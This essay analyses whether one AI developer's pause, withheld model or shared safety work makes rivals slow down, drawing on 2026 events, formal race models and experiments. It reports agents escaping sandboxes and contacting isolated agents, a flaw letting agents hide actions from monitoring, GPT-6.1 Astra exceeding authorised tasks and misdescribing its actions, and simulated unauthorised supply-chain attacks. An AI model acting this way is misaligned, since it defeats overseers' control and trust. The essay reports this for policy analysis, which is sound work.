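OpenAI continued security testing while training was paused. It set teams of agents to break out of its restricted research environments, and they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web, which OpenAI reported to its maintainers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses before training resumed.

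Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. It can't have trained and tested a new model in two days, so the release was not an attempt to exploit OpenAI's absence. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases show that Google kept putting products on the market, but not whether it started a training run sooner, or made one larger, because OpenAI had stopped.

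On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI said that it had paused despite the competitive disadvantage, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. The pause did not push OpenAI out of the top place, which it was sharing with Anthropic by late November, but without the pause it might have been ahead.

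OpenAI also paused work other than training. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face incident and moved the engineers to securing its systems. A rival that counted only the 11 days would underestimate what OpenAI had given up.

### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

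On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January.

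Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving model capabilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News. It has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters to make theft harder. The transfers may slow the company for longer than the delay lasts if the engineers stay in their new jobs after January.

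The company also said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. It is holding back some newer models from general release until it can detect misuse better. It kept selling its existing products, including Claude Fable 5.2, which had come out on 9 November.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves the attention it received, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to improve protection against theft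 of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Rivals could have reacted to the delay five weeks before the essay appeared, because the prospectus had already disclosed it. In those weeks OpenAI and Google both released new flagship models. Both models must have been well advanced by 26 October, so their release is very weak evidence of whether either company changed its plans. If a rival began a larger training run in November to take advantage of the gap, the results would probably not reach customers until 2027.

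Altman and Brockman replied for OpenAI a few hours after Amodei's essay, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Companies could raise these limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI also promised to publish regular results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a step towards a common yardstick. Republic World and UA.News report no new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's. However, a reply written within hours is poor evidence of what a company will do over the following months, and OpenAI could point out that it had already paused.

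Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. The essay can't account for the whole rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day as the index provider MSCI added it to its global indexes. Still, the rise gave a rival that was considering a pause some reason to worry less about its own valuation.

### A pledge that a rival matched

In September, by contrast, one company's commitment quickly drew a matching one. At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He committed Anthropic, regardless of what anyone else did, to taking in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

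Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman wrote at 12.30 p.m. that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct and the details needed working through. By Berkowitz's account, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Agreeing in public is easy, and the four men did not all promise the same thing. OpenAI went furthest, making the same commitment on embedded evaluators that Anthropic had just made. Hassabis backed the direction in general terms, and Google began its run of Gemini 4 releases about a month later. This didn't break his word, since Amodei had said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. But it does show why we can't judge how fast a company is moving from its endorsement.

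OpenAI's promise looks much more like a response than any of the pauses do. It came soon after Anthropic's and concerned the same specific measure. A general rise in concern about safety could have led to many different steps, so it would be a coincidence if OpenAI had independently chosen this one just then.

Anthropic may nevertheless have changed less than the order of events suggests. Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting, which Siddiqui reported the day before the essay appeared. OpenAI had also already let outsiders examine its systems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI might well have expanded such reviews anyway. Anthropic's example probably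 affected the timing and form of the promise more than OpenAI's willingness to let evaluators in.

The companies have had trouble keeping the promise. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, recommended similar steps across the industry. So even a company that had ignored Anthropic's example would have heard the idea from the government.

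This kind of pledge is easier to match than a pause because a company can admit evaluators and keep training at full speed. It does not have to give up its competitive position or trust its rivals to do the same. The quick match on evaluators is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would match a six-week delay.

A few days after Amodei's essay, Altman revealed that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to improve a model substantially. He hoped that other laboratories would build on the practice, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. In November Amodei proposed that the law should require companies to assess risks before each new training run. This could also look like imitation, but Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments, though only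 for models that companies sell.

### Response or common cause?

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026, just after both had accidents with their agents. Those accidents could have led each company to slow down regardless of what the other did, so the similar timing doesn't show that one influenced the other.

A common cause can make two developers slow down in the same months even if neither responds to the other. Suppose that a scare affects the whole industry in half of all months, and that developers A and B each independently slow down with a probability of 80% in those months and 10% in the others. Over a long period, B will slow down in 72% of the months in which A does, but in only 23% of the months in which A doesn't. B would have done the same whatever A chose, so there is act-act independence, but an observer who didn't know about the scares might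 think that A's restraint made B three times as likely to hold back. Comparing only the months with a scare would reveal the mistake, because B slows down in 80% of them whether or not A does.

The accidents fit this pattern. Anthropic's misconfigured tests went back to April, before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's troubles did not cause them. OpenAI attributed its August pause to one of its own accidents and one of its own models, and its September pause to another accident. Amodei mentions another shared cause in his first essay: since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster across the industry because it was helping to build its successors. Public alarm and the coming elections also affected every company at once.

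Companies' statements about their motives are limited evidence, because a chief executive would rather tell the public that he stopped out of responsibility than that his main competitor had made it commercially safe to stop.

Anthropic also reacted to events at OpenAI, but to an accident rather than a pause. Amodei said the attack on Hugging Face was one of two things that convinced him to call for a slower pace, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. If OpenAI had disclosed the same accident without pausing, he would have had the same reason for alarm, and perhaps a stronger one. Anthropic's reaction therefore shows that news of an accident at one developer can affect another, but it isn't evidence that one developer's restraint leads others to hold back.

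The best test would be a pause whose cause affects only one company. OpenAI's pause after its configuration error in September comes close. The error gave other developers no direct reason to stop, so if they slowed down soon afterwards, it is more likely that they were responding to OpenAI. Anthropic decided on its delay before 26 October. But Amodei had called for a slower pace on 12 September, before OpenAI's pause began, and the delay did not start until November, a month after OpenAI had resumed training. This timing makes it seem unlikely that Anthropic wanted to hold back only while OpenAI did. It may still have learned from OpenAI's example that a company could survive a short pause.

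If developers slowed down only because of their own accidents, those that had none should have carried on as before, whereas if restraint spread by example, some of them should have slowed down too. Google's releases and Meta's apparent acceleration are weak evidence for the first explanation. Releases are a poor guide to training, and Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, so it is unclear which developers had none.

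The size and timing of rivals' reactions would also help. A rival that was slowing down in response to a pause would probably slow down more for a long one than for a short one, and might speed up again when it ended. A rival that saw an opening would speed up soon after it heard the news, by moving chips from customers to training or starting its next run earlier. Four episodes of restraint at two companies are too few to estimate such a relationship statistically, so the internal records of each decision matter more: when the managers first discussed it, what they knew about their rivals that day, and what they had planned to do otherwise.

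Embedded evaluators could collect some of this information. With the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, they could record the planned start of a training run before anyone postponed it, which would also answer the complaint that only Anthropic knows its original date. They would have to record the plans of companies that had not paused too, because the aim is to explain why a rival changed its plans. Altman has said that the companies should not have to operate with so little understanding of one another's development practices.

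## How much can one developer's slowdown achieve in a formal model?

In a formal model, we can change one developer's choice, keep everything else the same and calculate how its rivals respond. Nobody could do that with the pauses of 2026. The result depends on what the model assumes about the developers' aims and the source of the danger. The two models below differ most on the source of the danger.

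### A race in which carelessness buys speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds, so the losers' precautions have no effect on the danger.

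A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Enmity, *e*, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, *μ*, sets how much skill counts compared with carelessness. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by cutting corners, because differences in skill are usually bigger than the advantage from doing so.

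In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team. But it also takes an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so in equilibrium each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk.

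Knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its precautions until the second team can no longer gain by taking even fewer. It is less careful when its advantage is smaller.

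More teams usually mean more risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With *μ* = 10, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate what happens if one team holds back, but their two-team case is simple enough to work out. Take *μ* = *e* = 1, and suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both teams start at a safety level of 0.5. Team A then commits itself to complete safety, and B can see this. If B stays at 0.5, it wins seven races in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. But B does better by raising its own safety level. At safety level *s*, it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about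 0.82. B then still wins two races in three, and the risk falls to 12%. B becomes more careful because it would win most races anyway, so it gains more from making its AI safer than from extra speed. A's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33.

A third team makes A's restraint much less effective. When A commits to complete safety, the other two raise their safety from 0.33 to 0.48, and the risk falls from 67% to 50%. That is a quarter of the reduction the three could achieve if all were completely safe. A then wins less than 4% of the time, and its payoff drops from 0.11 to 0.04. Less than one percentage point of the reduction comes directly from A's own safety, because A so rarely wins. The rest depends on the rivals seeing A's choice and believing it.

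### A prize and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan assumes instead that a catastrophe can start at any developer, whether or not it is winning. Three equal developers race from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. It chooses once what share to devote to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

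At a 50% research share, the developer takes 18 months to finish. Halving the share delays the finish only to month 22, because research has diminishing returns and a slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage.

The danger comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from moving to each stronger, untested one. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research cuts the later danger to 36% of what it would have been, so a slow developer is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. With all three at 50%, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%, and a catastrophe leaves every developer with nothing.

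If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. Arriving earlier makes a developer more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals tied with each other wins it 55% of the time.

Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. In his baseline, *V* is higher when the developers are going faster.

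1. If it alone delays by a month, total hazard falls by *V*/3, because it accounts for a third of the danger.
2. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse.
3. It stops slowing down when *V*/3 equals 2.75%, which makes *V* 8.25%.

The general condition for equilibrium is

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

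where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the advantage that a month's head start gives in the contest, and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake. In the baseline these are 3, 0.25%, 0.075 and 0.5.

If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, each month of delay reduces the hazard by the whole of *V*, and nobody's odds get worse. The only remaining loss is the 0.25%. The best common rule therefore cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. Arrival then takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance is 47%.

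### One developer's restraint against a common rule

Gan then holds one developer at a low research share and lets the other two choose their best replies. Without restraint, all three have a research share of 50% and the risk is 75%.

| Restrained developer's share | Each rival's share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all adopt its share | Part of the common gain it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
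| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The figures in the first row are consistent with the rest of the paper, although the rounded risks would give 26% instead of 27%. Most of the fall from 75% to 57% is a direct effect. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to 61%, so their response adds about four of the 18 points. In the three-team race above, by contrast, almost the whole effect came from the response. The results differ because of whether a developer that loses the race can still cause the catastrophe.

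The 27% figure also understates the effect of one developer's restraint. Because the three risks overlap, the last reductions in risk lower the probability most, and a common rule includes those last reductions. Measured in cumulative hazard, one developer's restraint achieves about 40% of what the common rule does.

The slowdown has much less effect on the arrival date. Under the paper's formula for arrival times, rivals with a 35% share finish in month 20 instead of month 18. The restrained developer finishes about four years after them and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though everyone is more likely to survive, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. A developer in this position could truthfully say that its restraint would help, but that others would benefit while it ended up worse off.

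The first row also describes a developer that almost stops capability research for years. The actual pauses of 2026 were planned to last days or weeks, so the 18 points are not an estimate of what any of them achieved.

### Why the rivals slow down

When one developer in this model holds back, its two rivals also slow down because they have more to lose. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to about a half, so what it can expect to keep if there is no catastrophe rises from 2 (its business plus a third of the prize) to 2.5. Their slowdown does not depend on trusting the restrained developer, copying it or learning from it.

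A month's head start also becomes slightly more valuable, rising from 0.050 to 0.056, because a lead changes the odds more in an even contest between two developers than in one between three. But the stake grows faster, so the head start falls from 2.5% of the stake to 2.25%, and each rival accepts a little more delay.

When one of three equal developers slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a developer's business, but speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times the business, so rivals don't respond to a very small slowdown. If the developer drops out of the contest completely, the same formula gives a much lower threshold, at a prize worth as much as the business. If there are only two developers and one drops out, the other slows down whatever the size of the prize, because it has no rival left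 to beat.

### How the size of the danger and the prize changes the answer

The 75% risk is a judgement, not a measurement, and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan repeats the main comparison with a 25% risk. In that case, racing developers accept a month's delay only if it cuts hazard by at least 1.7%, and the best common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

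He does not report the effect of one developer's restraint in this case, but his figures imply the direct effect. If one developer adopts the common rule's share and its rivals stay at 50%, the risk falls from 25% to about 18.5%. This reduction of 6.5 points is smaller than the 14 points in the more dangerous race, but it is a larger part of the gain from joint restraint, about 31% compared with 20%, because smaller risks overlap less. Someone who thinks the danger is low should therefore expect less from any restraint, but should also be less convinced by the claim that only joint restraint works.

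The prize strongly affects how fast all developers go. If it is worth 1 instead of 3, and a head start counts for as much as before, racing developers devote only 8% of their computing power to capability research and the risk is 49%. If it is worth 9, they devote 95%, the limit, and the risk is 81%. If the prize were awarded by a lottery that ignored speed, they would devote 0.33% and the risk would be 12%. They would then already be holding back nearly as much as a common rule requires, so one company's extra restraint would add little.

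Adding developers has an effect similar to enlarging the prize. Two developers devote 11% to research, three devote 50%, and four or five devote the maximum. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a different approach in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and reach a similar conclusion. They fix the industry's total resources and find that splitting them among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

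Gan assumes a 50% research share and then works out how much a head start must matter to produce it, so the model does not explain why developers race as fast as they do. For some inputs, no value of a head start produces 50%. If the journey at full speed takes less than about 13 months, he can't make 50% an equilibrium, and if he keeps the baseline value of a head start, developers race at the 95% limit. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, impatience alone would push the research share above 50%.

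Going slowly helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Without that progress, a slow developer would spend more months with a dangerous system, a racing developer would not slow down, and a common rule would not require any slowdown. The direct effect would also be much smaller if all three developers' systems shared the same hidden flaw.

Finally, developers in the model can't change speed after seeing what a rival does, so one can't slow down, wait to see whether others follow, and speed up again if they don't. Models of agreements between rivals, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allow such responses.

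### What people and language models did in a race game

Both models assume that rivals calculate their best reply. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually respond. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe, which moved their company one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

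The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at a random time. The company in front won 100, but a setback could wipe out everything it had earned. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers' two preregistered predictions failed. People played Unsafe as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the researchers found that the rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe, depending on the analysis. Since players had only two moves, this also means that they played Safe more often after the rival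 had played Safe.

That fits the idea that players answer restraint with restraint, but it doesn't establish it, because the rivals' moves weren't assigned at random. A player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, which the rival shares, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the association as cause and effect. In a further analysis that allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the original association may therefore reflect differences between cautious and reckless pairs.

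The finding in the paper's title, that players take fewer risks when they are ahead, is also weak evidence that a rival would take fewer risks after overtaking a restrained company. The researchers found this pattern only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. A rival would overtake by choosing Unsafe, and for players who had just done so, the estimate was in the opposite direction, toward more risk when ahead.

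The researchers also simulated how strategies would spread if players imitated successful ones. When imitation was strong and the maximum risk was 90%, starting Safe and then copying the rival did best. When the maximum risk was 10%, always playing Unsafe did best.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares how seven language models played the same game with how people played it in the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

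The models also differed in how much their choices tracked the rival's. Pham and colleagues fitted a separate statistical predictor to each group's choices. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. Even for people the predictor was poor, with a balanced accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

It is even harder to tell whether the models responded to their rivals, because each model played against a copy of itself. Two copies that follow the same rule will often make the same move without either responding to the other. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies faced the same risk, so one copy's last move predicted the other's next move.

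It is also doubtful that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Describing the company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested with both descriptions.

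In this game, a setback hurts only the winner, so one player's caution doesn't improve the other's chance of survival. To test whether one player's restraint leads the other to show restraint when the danger is shared, researchers would have to use a game in which either player can ruin both, and randomly assign some participants a partner programmed to stay Safe.

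## Do withholding a model and sharing safety work differ from pausing?

Players in the race game could only speed up or slow down, but a real developer can also withhold a model or share its safety work without slowing its training.

| Act | The developer's own capability | What others receive | What it can change most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Grows more slowly or not at all | Time to catch up | When a dangerous system first arrives |
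| Withholding | Keeps growing | No access, or access for a few | How much harm the model causes in users' hands |
| Safety sharing | Keeps growing | Methods, test results and warnings | How risky every developer's systems are |

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it.

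Attackers and defenders can both use such an ability, so Anthropic tried to give it only to defenders. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Google, a direct rival, was also a launch partner and could use the model for defensive security work (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and planned to charge after that, so it did not give up all income from the model. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

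Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. OpenAI had one about three weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, and no model before Mythos Preview had completed it at all. That difference is too small to rank the two models, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of other hacking tasks.

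OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.5 in three weeks, so it must already have been close to the same capability when Anthropic made its announcement. Keeping Mythos Preview off the market therefore did little or nothing to delay OpenAI. It could still affect when attackers got the capability, because OpenAI also put strict guardrails on its public models and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. Both companies faced the same danger, so OpenAI may have done this for its own reasons rather than because Anthropic had. Axios notes that by early May the White House had reportedly urged Anthropic not to widen access, so Anthropic's restraint was no longer purely voluntary.

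### How long a withheld capability stays scarce

Defenders have a head start until the developer releases the model or someone else makes an equally capable one available to attackers, whichever comes first. A rival that matches the model but also restricts it does not end the head start, but an open-weight developer that matches it would, because it can't control who uses its model. Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. By that estimate, defenders would have had until October or November 2026, counting from the April announcement.

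The partners used the time to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has checked, reported and repaired it, and Anthropic said these steps had become the bottleneck. If maintainers could repair 1,000 flaws a month, 3,000 of the 10,000 would still be open to attack after a seven-month head start.

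Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June and predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would eventually need such tools. Wider access creates a conflict because each new user helps with the repairs but also adds another way the model could reach someone who would misuse it.

Anthropic's own models kept getting more capable in the meantime. It followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 and later Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic, reports that Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity, biology and healthcare benchmarks. A pause in training would have delayed both successors, whereas withholding a model could slow them only indirectly, by reducing the income that pays for training.

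OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a far weaker model that could write passable paragraphs of text. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November. But in August two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's restraint therefore kept a full-size model from the public for about six months, and withholding GPT-2 for another 11 weeks achieved little.

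Gokaslan and Cohen would have had much less reason to build a copy of GPT-2 if OpenAI had released the original. They argued that others could build one too, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. Withholding a model can therefore prompt someone to build a substitute, although only a few rich companies could afford to do that with a model like Mythos. OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may be because the staged release worked, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

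### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic worried about what people would do with Mythos Preview, while OpenAI worried that GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, would not stay within its instructions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks that testers had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests inaccurately described what it had done. By OpenAI's measures, it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

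Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved in another respect: it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and stopping it from doing things nobody had authorised.

If OpenAI keeps back a model that misreports its own actions, that model misleads no customers, whatever other companies sell. Rivals therefore can't undo this kind of withholding as they could with a hacking tool, where a second company could give attackers what they wanted by releasing a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview. The remaining risk is that OpenAI's customers switch to something worse. In this case they could stay with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but the AI Security Institute found it more likely than two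 earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target through the software or suppliers it relies on.

OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. Shelving the product therefore delayed it and gave OpenAI a chance to make it safer, but the company still had the underlying capability.

Withholding a model also does not prevent accidents inside a laboratory. The OpenAI agent whose escape led to the 11-day pause in September was a research model still in training, not GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Keeping that model off the market would not have prevented the escape, but stopping training and internal use could prevent another. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases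 to users, which suggests it accepts more risk from the models it uses in-house.

Withholding a model can also give a company a competitive advantage if the company still uses it in-house. A company that keeps its best model for its own AI research gets help that rivals can't buy, and rivals can't train their models on that model's answers. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research slightly restrains this in-house use, which a limit on sales cannot do.

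### What one developer's discovery can do for the others

Safety sharing is close to a best-shot case, because one developer's success can help everyone who learns of it. In the earlier example, the three developers each add an independent 20% chance of catastrophe, for a combined chance of 48.8%. Suppose A discovers a method that cuts a developer's risk to 15%.

| What A does | Total chance of catastrophe |
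|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8% |
| Uses the method alone | 45.6% |
| Shares it, and B and C adopt it | 38.6% |
| Drops out of the race | 36% |

Sharing the method achieves more than three times as much as A using it alone, and almost as much as A dropping out, while A keeps competing. No agreement is necessary, but the benefit shrinks if B or C doesn't adopt the method. If B adopts it and C does not, the total is 42.2%.

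Repairs to shared software come closest to this ideal. Mythos Preview found flaws in OpenBSD, in the video software FFmpeg and in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers. Anthropic reported the flaws, and the maintainers fixed them. Everyone who installs the repaired versions is safer, including Anthropic's competitors, who don't have to trust Anthropic or change how they train their models. OpenAI's report of a flaw in the compression tool Brotli had the same advantage. Anthropic also promised to publish what it learned within 90 days, and by June it was giving the tools it had built for finding flaws to trusted security teams that requested them.

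In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models that the other had already released, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models avoided many factual errors by refusing to answer, up to 70% of the time in some tests. An outsider can find problems that a company did not think to test for. Unlike publishing a method, cross-testing required the companies to cooperate, since each gave the other access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

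It is harder to show that the exchange changed either company's models. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on several of the problems, including the tendency to help with misuse. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the two companies published their findings, and it was already working on those problems. To credit the exchange, we would need to know which changes OpenAI made because of Anthropic's tests.

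The evidence is much clearer that the industry adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to make AI do what people want, and the leading developers have since used it in their chatbots. They also had a commercial reason to use it. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that such techniques have arguably been crucial to making AI useful, and so to its commercial success.

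Companies adopted RLHF quickly, but it also improved their products, so its spread is weak evidence about whether they would adopt a safety method that made their products worse.

Developers give up almost nothing by reading another company's incident report. After reading OpenAI's account of the September accident, they could check whether their own agents could get out in the same way. Amodei's reaction to the attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of influence than similar safety practices at two companies, because he named the accident as a reason.

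### What adoption costs a rival

Any developer can read a published safety method, but using it usually has drawbacks. Safeguards that block hacking requests also block some legitimate security work, so Anthropic planned a programme for affected professionals to apply for exemptions. A rival that copied the safeguards would annoy the same kind of customer. Part of OpenAI's difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra was a similar trade-off, since training a model to ask for permission more often could make it give up more easily.

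In the three-developer example, if A already uses the new method, B's adoption raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 54.4% to 57.8%. B loses its whole business in a catastrophe, so it gains from adopting the method if this costs less than about 6% of that business. A and C become safer too, and if their businesses are as large as B's, the three together would gain even if adoption cost B almost 18% of its business. When the cost is between these two figures, B will turn down the method even though A has given it away and the group would gain from B using it.

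Sharing safety work also has disadvantages for the developer. Its researchers spend time on explanations and tools, and a detailed account of how it controls a model may reveal something about how it built the model. If a safety method also makes AI more useful, as RLHF did, publishing it helps rivals compete.

### The argument that safety work can backfire

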